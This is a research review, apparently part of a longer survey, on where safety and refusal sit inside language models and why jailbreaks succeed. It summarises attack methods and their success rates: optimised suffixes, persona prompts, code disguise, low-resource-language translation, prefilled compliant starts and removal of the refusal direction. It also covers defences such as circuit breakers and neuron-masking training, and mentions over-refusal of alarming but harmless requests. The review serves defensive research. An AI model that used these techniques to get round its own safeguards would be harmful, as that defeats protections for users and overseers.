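Other researchers report that freezing works. Li, Yao and colleagues froze every weight in their "safety layers" and found that their models stayed much safer during fine-tuning than when they trained all the weights. Li and Kim (*Superficial Safety Alignment Hypothesis*, ICLR 2026) report that freezing about 7.5% of a model's components let it keep its safety while it adapted to new tasks. They hypothesise that safety training mainly teaches a model to choose between fulfilling and refusing a request, and that a few units are enough for this.

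The choice of model can't fully explain the disagreement, because Li, Yao and colleagues included Llama 2 7B chat in their study. The amount frozen can't fully explain it either. Their safety layers in that model, 6 to 14, make up 28% of its layers, while Wei and colleagues froze 29% of the weights and saw no benefit after 50 or 100 examples. Li and Kim froze much less.

How the frozen weights are arranged could matter more. Wei and colleagues froze individual weights scattered through every matrix. Suppose a row of a matrix has weights 2, 1 and 1, and its inputs are all 1, so its output is 4. If the first weight is frozen and training moves the other two to −1, the output falls to 0 even though the most important weight hasn't changed. Freezing the entire row would have kept its output at 4 for the same inputs. Freezing whole units or layers therefore preserves what they compute, while freezing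 scattered weights may preserve very little.

Freezing a layer only partly protects it, because training can still alter the layers below it, which changes its inputs, or the layers above it, which changes how the model uses its output. Freezing layers 6 to 14 leaves the other 23 layers trainable.

Differences in fine-tuning are another likely source of disagreement between studies. In Wei and colleagues' experiment, freezing 48% of the weights lowered the attack success rate by 19 points after fine-tuning on ten examples, but did not lower it after 50. The same frozen region can look protective or useless depending on how far the training goes. A study with a lower learning rate, fewer steps or less damaging data would be more likely to find that freezing helps. Freezing failed in Wei and colleagues' experiment with ordinary instructions, although harmful examples should be a harder test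 because they train the model directly against refusal.

Wei and colleagues scored responses by checking for refusal phrases. Fine-tuning can change how a model words its refusals, so this method could also have made the damage look worse than it was.

Even if freezing a region protected a model's safety training, that would not by itself confirm that the right region had been found. Li, Su and colleagues could not reproduce the boundaries of the safety layers. If freezing layers 6 to 14 protects Llama 2, freezing nine other layers might protect it too. To find out, researchers would have to fine-tune one model on the same data several times, freezing the same number of weights each time but choosing them differently: scattered weights, whole units, the proposed safety layers or randomly chosen layers.

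Researchers testing whether freezing protects safety would also have to measure how well each version of the model learned the new task, because a frozen model that still refuses harmful requests may have learned very little. Li, Li and colleagues note that freezing safety parameters limits how far a model can adapt. Ponkshe and colleagues' results suggest why, since the directions in which alignment changed the weights most are also useful for learning maths. Zhao and colleagues try to reduce this conflict by separating safety neurons from the "foundation neurons" that support general ability before they fine-tune a model on a new task.

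## Jailbreaks and the parts of representation space that safety training covers

Pruning, freezing and fine-tuning act on a model's weights. A jailbreak changes only the input, so the parts that produce refusals stay intact. One explanation for why jailbreaks work is that safety training teaches a model to refuse only when a request's vector falls in a certain region of representation space. If the training examples are mostly plainly worded English requests, that region may cover little else. The same request could then land outside it when reworded, translated or presented as an image.

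Jain and colleagues saw something like this in their models of an artificial language, where successful jailbreaks produced activations similar to those of safe inputs. The claim is about which inputs trigger refusal, not which layers produce it.

### Mismatched generalisation

The idea goes back to *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023), which proposes two reasons why safety training fails. The first is "competing objectives". Developers train a model to predict text, follow instructions and be safe, and a prompt can make these aims conflict. The second is "mismatched generalisation". Pretraining uses far more varied text than safety training does, so a model gains abilities that its safety training doesn't cover. When a request relies on one of these abilities, the model carries it out instead of refusing.

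Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt tested commercial models from OpenAI and Anthropic whose internals they could not inspect. Their evidence is that prompts designed around the two principles often worked. They also predicted that the mismatch could be worse in larger models unless developers broadened safety training to match. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) restates the idea in terms of the domains of language that training covers and cautions that researchers still do not properly understand why safeguards fail.

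Mismatched generalisation is a claim about training data. It does not by itself imply that jailbreak prompts fall in parts of representation space that safety training missed. A request can look nothing like the safety examples as text and still produce a similar vector if the lower layers extract the same meaning from both. To find out where jailbreak prompts fall, researchers have to measure their vectors.

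### Mapping jailbreak prompts

In *Shaping the Safety Boundaries*, Gao, Geng and colleagues (2024) used 32,507 prompts, which included harmless instructions, plain harmful requests, and harmful requests altered by seven jailbreak methods. For each prompt, they recorded the vector at the last token in every layer of Vicuna 7B. They then projected the vectors onto a map that preserves the distances between them as closely as possible.

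The vectors for plain harmful requests formed a cluster, whose edge Gao and colleagues call the safety boundary. Less than 40% of the jailbreak vectors fell inside it. The jailbreaks' shift away from the cluster began in the low layers and was strongest in the low and middle ones. Earlier studies had disagreed about which layers matter most, which Gao and colleagues attribute to small samples, typically about 100 prompts. One earlier set-up placed most jailbreaks among the harmless requests when it used 100 prompts of each type, but with thousands, about half of the jailbreaks lined up with the harmful requests.

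The maps show that jailbreak prompts are represented differently from plain harmful requests, but they do not show that the model no longer represents the harm. A long prompt in an unusual format should have an unusual vector whatever it asks for. Harmless requests in the same format would be the natural control. If they landed in the same place as the jailbreak prompts, the format alone would explain the shift.

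To estimate the boundary's position, the researchers pushed the vectors of harmful requests in random directions and looked for the distance at which resistance fell fastest. This distance was shortest in the low layers, which they took as a sign of vulnerability. But the low layers may seem fragile only because their vectors are shorter. A large enough random push disrupts anything a model does, and the same push changes a short vector proportionally more. If vectors have length 20 in a low layer and 200 in a high one, a push of 15 is 75% of the first length and 7.5% of the second.

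Their defence is a better test, because it moves the vectors back and checks whether resistance returns. In a few layers, it replaces each coordinate x with

x′ = α tanh(β(x − μ)) + μ

where μ is a typical value for that layer, and α and β set how tightly the formula compresses values around it. With μ = 0, α = 2 and β = 0.5, a coordinate of 0.5 becomes 0.49, while one of 10 becomes 2. Ordinary values barely change and extreme ones shrink. The table shows the share of harmful prompts that each model resisted, before and after.

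| Type of jailbreak | Vicuna 7B | Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Optimised suffix | 4% → 100% | 50% → 100% |
| Automatically optimised prompt | 6% → 44% | 98% → 100% |
| Rewriting by another model | 30% → 76% | 72% → 92% |
| Fixed template | 10% → 58% | 74% → 100% |

Vicuna's answers to ordinary instructions hardly changed in quality, so the model had not simply started refusing everything. Unusual activations therefore seem to be a large part of why suffix jailbreaks work.

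The other jailbreak types fit less well. With the defence on, the share of jailbreak vectors inside the harmful cluster rose to 100% by the researchers' measure, yet Vicuna still failed to resist more than half of the automatically optimised prompts. Having a prompt's vector in the harmful cluster is apparently not enough to make this model refuse. Vicuna is also an awkward choice for mapping what safety training covers, because its developers gave it no dedicated safety training.

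### Recognising harm and deciding to refuse

A vector can be in the "harmful" part of the space without causing a refusal if the model represents harmfulness and refusal separately, as Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) argue in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*. (This is a different team from the one that searched for safety neurons.) They compared vectors at the last token of the user's instruction and at the last template token after it. Both positions can attend to the whole request.

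The informative cases are the harmful requests that the model answered and the harmless ones that it refused. The answered harmful requests lay closer to other harmful requests at the end of the instruction, but closer to answered harmless requests at the end of the template. The refused harmless requests showed the reverse pattern. The vectors seem to group by harmfulness at the first position and by the model's coming decision at the second. In Llama 2, the directions for harmfulness and refusal have a cosine similarity of only about 0.1.

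Adding either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction makes a model refuse harmless requests. To distinguish their effects, Zhao, Huang and colleagues appended a question to each request, asking the model to answer "Certainly" if the request could cause harm and "No" if it could not. For harmless requests, adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No". They conclude that only the harmfulness direction changes the model's judgement of harm.

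The first half of this conclusion is sound, but the second is weaker. For harmful requests, adding the refusal direction changed a correct "Certainly" to "No", so it seems to push the answer towards "No" whatever the request. The answer for a harmless request would therefore stay "No" even if the direction also made the request seem harmful. In the online discussion of *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, a reader questioned whether answering "No" counts as refusing. One of the researchers replied that the direction may act in a shallow way, by eliciting refusal words directly. The same account reports that harmfulness directions vary with the category of risk, while refusal directions are more consistent.

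The refusal signal was low for jailbreak prompts in general, but the harm signal stayed high for some types of jailbreak. Fine-tuning a model to accept harmful requests also left the harm signal largely unchanged, as Lee and colleagues later found with their probes.

### How far the harm signal survives rewording

Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, checked both findings on 15 models. To find out whether a score follows a particular model's decision or only the text of the request, they compared pairs of models on requests that one refused and the other answered. Let π_AB be the chance that model A's score ranks a request A refused above one it answered. Their statistic is

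Π = π_AB + π_BA − 1

If both scores depend only on the text, they rank the requests identically. Because A refused exactly the requests B answered, a π_AB of 0.7 then implies a π_BA of 0.3, and Π is zero. If each score follows its own model's decision, and π_AB and π_BA are both 0.8, Π is 0.6.

For the score that Zhao, Huang and colleagues proposed, Π was 0.04 at the end of the instruction and 0.23 at the end of the template. The separation between the two positions therefore holds across many models. At the template position, the score began to follow the model's decision 40 to 50% of the way up the layers, close to the depth at which Lee and colleagues could restore refusal by patching Llama 3.1.

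The harm signal itself was less robust. Mishra and colleagues tested it on harmful requests with altered wording, persuasive framing or a jailbreak-style wrapper, mixed with harmless requests that sounded alarming or had the same kind of wrapper. The score had been almost perfect on plain requests, but its median AUROC on these was 0.62, where 0.5 is guessing. A classifier that used only words and word pairs reached 0.75. It had more training examples, but the internal score reached only 0.65 when given the same number.

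They also set the score's cut-off so that it flagged as many harmless prompts as each model refused. At that cut-off, the score flagged 23% of the harmful prompts, while the models refused 32%. For many reworded requests, we therefore cannot assume that the model recognised the harm but failed to act on it.

A linear probe trained on 2,000 examples per class reached 0.81 and, unlike the simpler score, did not lose accuracy under persuasive framing. The probe can therefore recover some information about harm that the simpler score misses, although overall it did about as well as a classifier using a separate model's sentence embeddings.

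Labelling replies by matching refusal phrases can also overcount harmful answers. Mishra and colleagues counted a reply as an answer if it contained no listed refusal phrase. When they audited 135 harmful prompts labelled this way, only 13 replies gave harmful help, and most of the rest were partial, sanitised or differently worded refusals. Zhao, Huang and colleagues also identified refusals by matching phrases, so the models may not have fully complied with some of the harmful requests counted as "accepted".

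### Different jailbreaks, different failures

In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) plotted three types of successful jailbreak by their harm and refusal readings in a late layer of Llama 3.1 8B. Prompts that gave the model a persona had a high harm reading and a low refusal reading. Requests disguised as code had low readings for both and landed near harmless prompts. Requests rewritten by another model had a low harm reading but a high refusal reading.

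Chua and colleagues conclude that jailbreaks work by suppressing one or both signals before the answer begins. The rewritten requests do not fit any simple version of this account, because the model complied even though the refusal signal was present. Either something later in the network overrode that signal, or the projection at this layer does not measure what determines the model's response.

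The harm signal returned strongly while the model answered the persona prompts and the rewritten requests, and more weakly while it answered requests disguised as code. By then, the context contained harmful text the model had written, so there was more harm to detect. Like the *Any-Depth Alignment* results, this shows that a model can detect harm in an answer and still continue writing it.

Further training gives some causal evidence that these types differ. Chua and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 on harmful requests paired with refusals, along with harmless conversations. The attack success rate fell from 47% to 5% for rewritten requests and from 66% to 4% for persuasive ones, but rose from 35% to 46% for requests disguised as code. More refusal training seems to have reached some neighbouring kinds of request but missed a more distant one, as the regional claim predicts. However, these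 results come from a single training run, and the data could have changed how the model responds to code for other reasons.

### Languages as a test case

Translating a request changes its words but keeps its meaning, so it is a good test of the regional claim. *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* tested three chat models on 572 harmful requests in each of 14 languages. Gemma 2 9B answered 0.4% of them in English, 8% in Korean and 57% in Yoruba. Llama 3.1 8B answered 2%, 29% and 83% in the same three languages.

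Even so, most of the languages shared a refusal direction. Removing a direction computed from German, Chinese or Thai requests raised the share of harmful requests the models answered to around 90% or more in the other languages where they normally refused. The directions for different languages were also roughly parallel. When a model answers a translated request that it would refuse in English, the translation has apparently failed to trigger the refusal mechanism that the English version triggers.

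A model can use the same refusal direction across languages and still refuse harmful requests less reliably in some of them. Suppose it refuses any request that lies above 0 along this direction. In English, harmful requests lie at +3 and harmless ones at −3, while in another language harmful requests lie at −1 and harmless ones at −5. The direction still separates the two groups in the second language, but the model answers both because both fall below 0.

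The researchers offer a slightly different explanation, that models separate harmful from harmless requests less clearly outside English. They measured this with the silhouette score, which is higher when each point lies close to its own group and far from the other. Their results for Llama 3.1 do not support the explanation very well.

| Language | Harmful requests answered | Silhouette score |
|---|---|---|
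| English | 2% | 0.50 |
| German | 4% | 0.22 |
| Thai | 10% | 0.24 |
| Chinese | 12% | 0.23 |
| Yoruba | 83% | 0.32 |

German has the lowest score, but its refusal rate is almost as high as English's. Yoruba has the second-highest score and by far the lowest refusal rate. The researchers attribute Yoruba's score to how compact its harmful group is. But the model refuses almost nothing in Yoruba despite that high score, so the score is missing something important, perhaps the position of the groups relative to the model's cut-off.

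In a more direct test of position, they computed the average difference between the representations of harmful requests that had slipped through and of those the model had refused. Moving refused requests along this difference made 20 to 70% of them slip through, and moving the others in the opposite direction made the model refuse nearly all of them. Position in this part of the space therefore has a causal effect on refusal.

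Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, extended the test to Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik, using Qwen2.5 14B. The model answered 25% of harmful requests in Belarusian, 88% in Bashkir and 92% in Tajik. Adding the English refusal direction reduced these figures to 1%, 41% and 43%. The refusal mechanism can evidently still produce many refusals in Bashkir and Tajik, but harmful requests in those languages rarely trigger it without this addition.

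In the other direction, transfer was poor. Removing the Bashkir direction left the model answering only 6% of English requests, about the same as before. Because a model that already answers 92% of requests can hardly answer many more, Ivanova measured the share of the remaining gap that each removal closed:

Δ = (share after − share before) / (1 − share before)

On this measure, the Bashkir and Tajik directions had little or no positive effect on either language, and Ivanova concludes that such directions do not work reliably anywhere. That conclusion is too strong for the Tajik direction, because removing it raised the share of Belarusian requests answered from 25% to 72%, which closes 63% of the gap. The measure is also unstable near the ceiling. In Tajik itself, a change of four percentage points moves Δ by 0.5.

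A refusal direction is hard to compute in a language where the model seldom refuses, so a weak direction may reflect poor data as much as a missing mechanism. Ivanova also found almost no separation between harmful and harmless requests in Yoruba (a silhouette score of 0.09), while the earlier study reported 0.29 for the smaller Qwen2.5 7B. Separation scores may vary too much with the model and layer to explain much by themselves.

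Studies of neurons find less in common between languages. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues found low overlap between languages' safety neurons, and *Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing* (Liang, Wang and Wang, 2026) reports that safety neurons overlap more among languages with plenty of training data than among those with little. These results are compatible with a shared refusal axis, and may help explain why requests in some languages move less far along it.

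### Images as a test case

Models that accept images convert a picture into vectors and feed them into the same layers that process text. If safety training used mostly text, harmful content in a picture could produce vectors in a part of representation space that the training never covered.

In *Targeted Interpretable Safety Neuron Enhancement for Multilingual Vision-Language Large Models*, Shi, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested related predictions in Qwen3-VL 8B. They used requests in ten languages, some with the harm mainly in the image and others mainly in the text. In each layer, they took the 3% of MLP neurons that mattered most on harmful inputs and excluded any that also ranked in the top 3% on harmless ones.

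Before any intervention, attacks succeeded 31% of the time when the harm was in the image and 20% when it was in the text. Switching off the safety neurons raised these rates to 51% and 58%, much more than switching off random neurons did. Scores on ordinary tasks barely changed relative to the random control. Refusal of harmful images therefore depends partly on a small set of neurons, but it was less frequent than refusal of harmful text to begin with and fell less when those neurons were switched off. This may be because harmful images engage these neurons less strongly than harmful text does, but the two kinds of request also differ in content, which could produce the same pattern.

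Languages with more safety neurons had lower attack success rates, with a correlation of −0.81 for image-led requests and −0.70 for text-led ones. The search began with the same number of neurons for every language and kept only those that were not also important for harmless inputs. The final count therefore reflects how differently the model processes harmful and harmless inputs in each language, and a higher count need not mean that more of the model is devoted to safety in that language.

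A masking experiment cannot show where a request given as an image falls in representation space. Researchers would need to compare the vectors for the same request given as text and as an image, with a harmless request in both forms as a control. Image encoders have their own layers, so the comparison should also vary which encoder layer supplies the image's vectors. If refusal weakened whenever those vectors moved away from the ones seen in safety training, the claim that safety training covers only part of representation space would have much better support.

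### Does localisation make a model brittle?

Explaining jailbreaks by the localisation of safety training conflates three different failures. The explanation is that safety training acts on a small part of the model, so a small disturbance, such as a jailbreak, can defeat it.

| Failure | Weights | Harm signal | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm not recognised | Unchanged | Low | Requests disguised as code |
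| Harm recognised, refusal not triggered | Unchanged | High | Persona prompts |
| Mechanism edited | Changed | Often still high | Fine-tuning on harmful examples |

Editing the model is the only jailbreak mechanism that follows directly from localisation. If refusal depends on a few weights or directions, changing them is enough to stop it. Arditi and colleagues confirmed this with a weight edit that disables refusal and has little effect on other abilities. The edit affects only a single direction, but it has to alter matrices throughout the network.

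A widely spread mechanism is not necessarily hard to edit. Fine-tuning can change every weight at once, and it needs only a consistent push against refusal. Chua and colleagues report that about 160 harmful examples undid their own safety training, and they attribute this to its narrow focus on two directions. But Lee and colleagues removed most refusals from six ordinary aligned models with 100 examples each, so the 160 figure does not show that Chua and colleagues' safety training was unusually fragile, although the set-ups differ.

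Localisation can explain failures that leave the weights unchanged only if a prompt can selectively disturb the small part of the model responsible for safety. Some evidence suggests that it can. In a preliminary analysis, Arditi and colleagues found that adversarial suffixes interfere with how the refusal direction spreads from one token position to the next. Wei, Huang and colleagues found that removing under 1% of Llama 2's weights made suffixes far more effective while leaving most ordinary refusals intact. Refusal seems to have a margin that both prompts and weight changes can use up. This links the failures but doesn't show that refusal is localised, because a refusal signal with contributions from every layer could also have a thin margin.

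Recognising harm depends on the range of inputs that the detectors cover, so a distributed mechanism can also fail. Suppose ten detectors in ten different layers all respond to openly criminal vocabulary. A reworded request that avoids this vocabulary gets past all ten. A single detector in one layer could be robust if it responded to the meaning of a request in any wording or language.

Spreading safety mechanisms across a model helps against jailbreak prompts when the mechanisms fail on different inputs. If three detectors each miss 20% of reworded harmful requests, all three miss 0.8% when their misses are independent, but 20% when they miss the same requests. Independence also increases false alarms if the model refuses whenever any detector fires. Three detectors that each wrongly flag 2% of harmless requests would together flag 5.9% if those errors are independent.

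When the model detects harm but doesn't refuse, spreading the refusal mechanism across more layers may not help at all. In the competing-objectives account, a prompt strengthens the tendency to comply until it outweighs the tendency to refuse. If the contributions toward refusal total 6 and the prompt adds 8 toward compliance, the model complies whether the 6 came from one layer or thirty.

To test whether localisation itself causes jailbreaks, researchers would need models that were trained on the same examples and refuse plain harmful requests equally often, but differ in how concentrated their refusal mechanisms are. If the models with more concentrated mechanisms were no easier to jailbreak, the number of parts involved in refusal would matter less than which inputs those parts respond to.

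## Training methods that strengthen a few layers or spread safety more widely

Researchers trying to make refusal more robust have produced models that differ in how concentrated their safety is. Some researchers train only a few layers, which should be enough if safety depends mainly on those layers. Others train the model with the parts that refusal relies on switched off, so that it has to learn to refuse without them. If concentration makes safety brittle, models trained with those parts switched off should resist jailbreaks better than models trained normally on the same examples.

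### Editing a few layers

In *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks via Layer-specific Editing*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2024) chose which layers to train by removing runs of consecutive layers, up to half the network, and recording which removals made a model answer harmful requests. They called the layers that appeared most often in those removals "safety layers". In all four models, these were mostly early layers, such as layers 2 to 6 of the 32 in Mistral 7B.

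They next looked for layers whose vectors already pointed towards a harmful answer when a jailbreak succeeded. They translated each layer's vector into scores for the words in the vocabulary and computed

T = score of the harmful answer's token / highest score of any token

If a layer gives "Sorry" 0.6 and "Sure" 0.4, and the model then writes "Sure", T is 0.67. Only the last three layers had an average T above 0.5. The researchers then adjusted the weights of the safety layers and three middle layers until the vectors in each of the last three layers translated into refusals.

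The table shows the results of editing different layers of Mistral. The attack success rate is the average over four types of jailbreak, and answer quality is a score out of 10 on ordinary conversations.

| Layers edited | Attack success rate | Answer quality |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96% | 7.26 |
| 4 | 21% | 6.94 |
| 13 | 25% | 7.13 |
| 26 | 87% | 7.04 |
| 2 to 9 | 9% | 6.64 |
| 2 to 6 and 13 to 15 | 11% | 7.08 |
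| 2 to 6 and 26 to 28 | 24% | 6.78 |

Changing one early layer was enough to produce most of the effect, but this doesn't show that Mistral's original refusals came from that layer. The unedited model answered 65% of plain harmful requests, so there was little refusal behaviour to locate. Editing layer 13 also worked nearly as well as editing layer 4, although layer 13 had not stood out in the deletion test.

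Layer 26 may have done badly because it is close to the end. A change in layer 4 passes through 24 more layers before it reaches layer 29, and each can build on it, while a change in layer 26 passes through only two. Any new behaviour might be easier to teach in early layers for this reason, and editing the same layers to teach something unrelated to safety would test that.

The training target mattered at least as much as the choice of layers. Zhao, Li and colleagues also trained LoRA adapters on the same examples, grading only the model's final output. Training only the safety layers this way noticeably improved resistance to just one type of jailbreak. Training every layer still left attack success rates of 34 to 71% across five types, compared with 8 to 13% for the edited model. More training data narrowed the gap but did not close it. Training the supposed safety layers is therefore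 not generally enough, even in the model where the researchers found them.

### Adding safety to a base model

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Safety Alignment via SAE-Constructed Low-Rank Subspace Adaptation*, tried to make pretrained models safer by training few parameters. Their method, SAILS, also uses LoRA. One of LoRA's two small matrices, B, determines the directions in which training can move a weight matrix's output, and LoRA normally learns these directions during training. Wang and colleagues instead used sparse autoencoders to find features whose activity differed between safe and unsafe answers, and initialised B with the directions of those features. They then trained on about 11,500 conversations in which the assistant stayed safe, mixed with ordinary instructions.

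They chose layers by plotting the features for safe and unsafe examples at each depth. In Gemma 2 2B, which has 26 layers, the two groups overlapped in layers 0 to 6, began to separate in layers 7 to 14 and were almost completely apart in layers 15 to 23. Another language model scored the trained model's answers to harmful requests from 1 (complete refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and scores of 1 or 2 counted as safe.

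| Layers trained | Safe answers | Fully compliant answers |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 95.4% | 3.8% |
| 15 | 95.4% | 4.0% |
| 20 | 96.2% | 3.2% |
| 5, 10, 15 and 20 | 96.8% | 2.6% |
| All 26 | 92.4% | 6.2% |

Wang and colleagues conclude that middle-to-late layers work better than early ones, but the differences are tiny. Layer 5 ties with layer 15 on safe answers, even though the plots show almost no separation at layer 5. The best result came from four layers spread over most of the network's depth, which we would hardly expect if safety were confined to one block.

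The drop was larger when they trained all 26 layers. They attribute this drop to layers that carry no safety information and so add noise. But doubling the number of directions in B from 16 to 32, while keeping the same four layers, had a similar effect, raising the share of fully compliant answers from 2.6% to 6.6%. Too many trainable weights could explain both results, so the drop is only weak evidence that the other layers are unsuitable. Training the same number of weights in every arrangement would separate the two explanations.

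The scoring may also overstate how well the method works. In one example, the trained model responded to a request about drug smuggling by asking who the user's favourite superhero was. The paper presents this as a refusal, but it looks more like confusion.

The two studies also got different results at similar depths. Editing a layer 81% of the way up Mistral barely helped, while training one 77% of the way up Gemma gave the best single-layer result. The best place to teach refusal seems to depend on the model and the training method, so it is weak evidence of where an aligned model's existing refusals come from.

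### Refusing after a harmful start

Qi and colleagues address shallow alignment by extending refusal training beyond the first few tokens of an answer. Each training example contains a harmful request, the opening of a harmful answer and then a refusal, so the model learns to stop partway through an answer as well as to refuse at the start.

Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, compared this remedy with later methods on five chat models and six types of jailbreak. They also removed the refusal direction from four of the models to find out how much refusal still depended on it. The table gives averages over the models. The last column is a check for over-refusal, using 50 harmless requests that sound alarming.

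| Training | Attack success rate, jailbreaks | Attack success rate, direction removed | Alarming but harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28% | 75% | 92% |
| Qi and colleagues' remedy | 11% | 12% | 59% |
| Latent adversarial training | 2% | 22% | 61% |
| DeepRefusal | 3% | 12% | 60% |
| Coalson and Hong's method | 2% | 3% | 80% |

The effect of Qi and colleagues' remedy varied widely between models. It cut the jailbreak success rate to between 2% and 3% in both Llama models and the smaller Gemma model, but only from 48% to 40% in Gemma 2 9B. The three models it protected best answered only 26 to 40% of the alarming but harmless requests, while the other two answered nearly all of them. Some of the protection therefore probably came from refusing requests just because they sounded dangerous.

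The remedy also made refusal much less dependent on one direction, although the training did not directly manipulate the model's internal vectors. With the direction removed, Llama 3 8B answered 93% of harmful requests before training and 9% after. DeepRefusal, which trains a model specifically to refuse without that direction, left the figure at 27%. Changing the training examples can evidently spread refusal over more of representation space, as Labunets' more varied refusals did.

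### Circuit breakers and latent adversarial training

Zou and colleagues introduced circuit breakers in 2024. This method trains a model so that internal states that lead to harmful answers are steered towards ones that produce nonsense. The training targets the state from which the model would write the harmful answer, so the method doesn't depend on the model recognising a particular jailbreak.

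Latent adversarial training alternates between two steps. The first finds a change to the model's internal vectors that makes it answer a harmful request. The second adjusts the weights until the model refuses despite that change.

Neither method is designed to create backups, and later tests show that a model can resist jailbreaks without having many. Latent adversarial training came close to the best result against jailbreaks in Coalson and Hong's comparison. But after this training, Llama 3 8B answered 38% of harmful requests when the refusal direction was removed, and Gemma 2 2B answered 47%.

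Dashtbani and Dmitrienko (2026), in *Addition by Subtraction*, found a similar split for circuit breakers in Llama 3 8B. The training cut the model's rate of answering jailbreak requests from 48% to 16%. They also used two methods to find the model's safety neurons, removed the neurons each method found, and scored the harmfulness of the model's answers from 0 to 1. After these removals, circuit breakers lowered the score from 0.81 to 0.16 with the first method, but only from 0.84 to 0.79 with the second. Refusal in this model still depended on a small set of neurons, but only the second method revealed this.

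Defences designed to survive malicious fine-tuning of openly released models also have weaknesses. *Jailbreaking Open-Weight LLM Defenses Without Fine-tuning*, presented at ICML 2026, reports that two simple tests raised attack success rates from under 10% to between 16% and 97%.

### Training without the refusal direction

DeepRefusal (Xie et al., 2025) removes the refusal direction at randomly chosen layers and tokens while the model learns to refuse. It also trains the model on answers that have already begun to comply. Coalson and Hong object that this hardens one existing mechanism instead of building others, because a model may learn a new direction and then depend on it.

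Their own method repeats three steps up to ten times:

1. Find a direction whose removal stops the current model from refusing.
2. Remove it, and every direction found in earlier rounds, from all layers at all tokens.
3. Train the model to refuse harmful requests while these directions are missing, and to stay close to its original answers on harmless requests.

The second step removes the whole subspace that these directions span, instead of a single direction. The model can't use any direction from an earlier round, so it has to learn another way to refuse.

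Coalson and Hong ran a control that removed only the newest direction in each round, with the same training examples and number of rounds. Both versions of Llama 3 8B had several directions that could cause refusal when added. But when the researchers removed all ten directions together, the version trained with the full method answered 1% of harmful requests and the control answered 97%. In Gemma 2 2B, jailbreaks succeeded about five times as often against the control, although the two versions had similar general accuracy and responded similarly to harmless requests.

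This is some of the best evidence that spreading refusal helps against jailbreaks, since extra data can't explain the difference. The ten-direction test is weaker evidence than it looks, because the model had been trained to refuse with those same directions removed. When Coalson and Hong computed a fresh direction for the finished Llama 3 model and removed it, the model answered 17% of harmful requests with one method of computing the direction and none with the other.

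In Llama 3, the first five extra directions were active on harmful requests, and each type of jailbreak weakened some of them more than others. The last five were barely active. Coalson and Hong suggest that the later rounds may have taught the model to refuse in ways that no single direction captures.

Spreading refusal over several directions also did little to extend refusal beyond the start of this model's answers. Jailbreak prompts succeeded only 0.5% of the time, the lowest rate among the five models. But when the researchers began its response with the first few words of a compliant answer, it continued with harmful content 84 to 88% of the time. The same training cut this figure to at most 5.5% in three other models.

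### Training without the safety neurons

Three studies from 2026 apply the same idea to neurons. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko look for MLP neurons whose activity differs most between closely matched harmful and harmless requests. They freeze these neurons and switch off the most important ones, then train the rest of the model with DPO. They switch off more as training continues, until none of the original safety neurons is active. After training, they switch all of these neurons back on, so the finished model should have both the original safety neurons and whatever replaced them.

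In Llama 3 8B, this lowered the harmfulness score after neuron removal from 0.81 to 0.11 with one method of finding neurons and from 0.84 to 0.03 with the other. It also lowered the score after removal of the refusal direction from 0.75 to 0.05, although the training had not included that intervention. The model answered 18% of jailbreak requests, down from 48%. The gains were smaller in Llama 3.2 3B, where the scores after the three removals were still 0.30 to 0.37 and the model answered 33% of jailbreak requests.

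*Mask2Shield* (Ying, Xu and colleagues, 2026) leaves every weight trainable but blocks the safety neurons' activity while the model learns to refuse. On harmless requests, all neurons stay active and the model learns to match the original model's answers. To test the result, the researchers searched for safety neurons again in the trained model and removed the new set, which is a fairer test than removing the old one.

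Their comparison includes three earlier kinds of training, with results taken from the paper on SafeNeuron, which freezes safety neurons during DPO so that other neurons have to learn. The table shows averages over nine of their ten models.

| Training | Harmful requests answered after neuron removal |
|---|---|
| None | 82% |
| Strengthen the safety neurons | 75% |
| Ordinary DPO on safety data | 47% |
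| DPO with the safety neurons frozen (SafeNeuron) | 29% |
| Refusal training with the safety neurons blocked (Mask2Shield) | 5% |

Strengthening the existing safety neurons hardly helped, as we would expect if the model still depended on them. More surprisingly, ordinary DPO accounts for about two thirds of SafeNeuron's improvement over the original models, though it isn't designed to spread safety. The benefit of freezing also varied widely. In Qwen2.5 14B, it cut the number of harmful requests answered from 255 to 56 out of 313, but in Gemma 7B the number was 23 with or without freezing. Mask2Shield's figure is not directly comparable with the others because the method used different training data.

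Ying and colleagues also deleted more and more neurons from a trained Llama 3.2 1B, starting with those most closely linked to safety. The attack success rate stayed below 6%, and by the time they had deleted 10% of the neurons, the model no longer wrote coherently. Deliberate training had made refusal hard to remove from this model without destroying its general ability, whereas the distributed view predicts the same difficulty for safety in general.

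### How much comes from the data

*NeuronGuard* (Gao, Quan and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest comparison between adding more refusal training and spreading safety more widely. This team, which is not the one that mapped jailbreak prompts, fine-tuned chat models on an ordinary task alongside safety training. In each layer, they labelled the 5% of activations with the largest weights in a harmfulness probe as "safety neurons". The training combined three losses. Two rewarded refusal, one with all neurons active and the other with the safety neurons switched off. The third, a consistency loss, penalised differences between the model's predictions in the two conditions.

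They tested versions of Llama 3.1 8B with some of these parts missing. The jailbreak figures below are averages over five types.

| Version | Attack success rate, jailbreaks | Attack success rate, neurons removed |
|---|---|---|
| No safety training | 25% | 89% |
| Refusal training only | 9% | 71% |
| Neurons switched off, no consistency loss | 11% | 78% |
| Full method | 1% | 4% |

Refusal training alone produced about 68% of the full method's gain against jailbreaks, but only about 21% of its gain against neuron removal. A drop in successful jailbreaks is therefore poor evidence that safety has spread more widely through the model, because most of the improvement can come from additional refusal examples even when the model still depends heavily on a few neurons.

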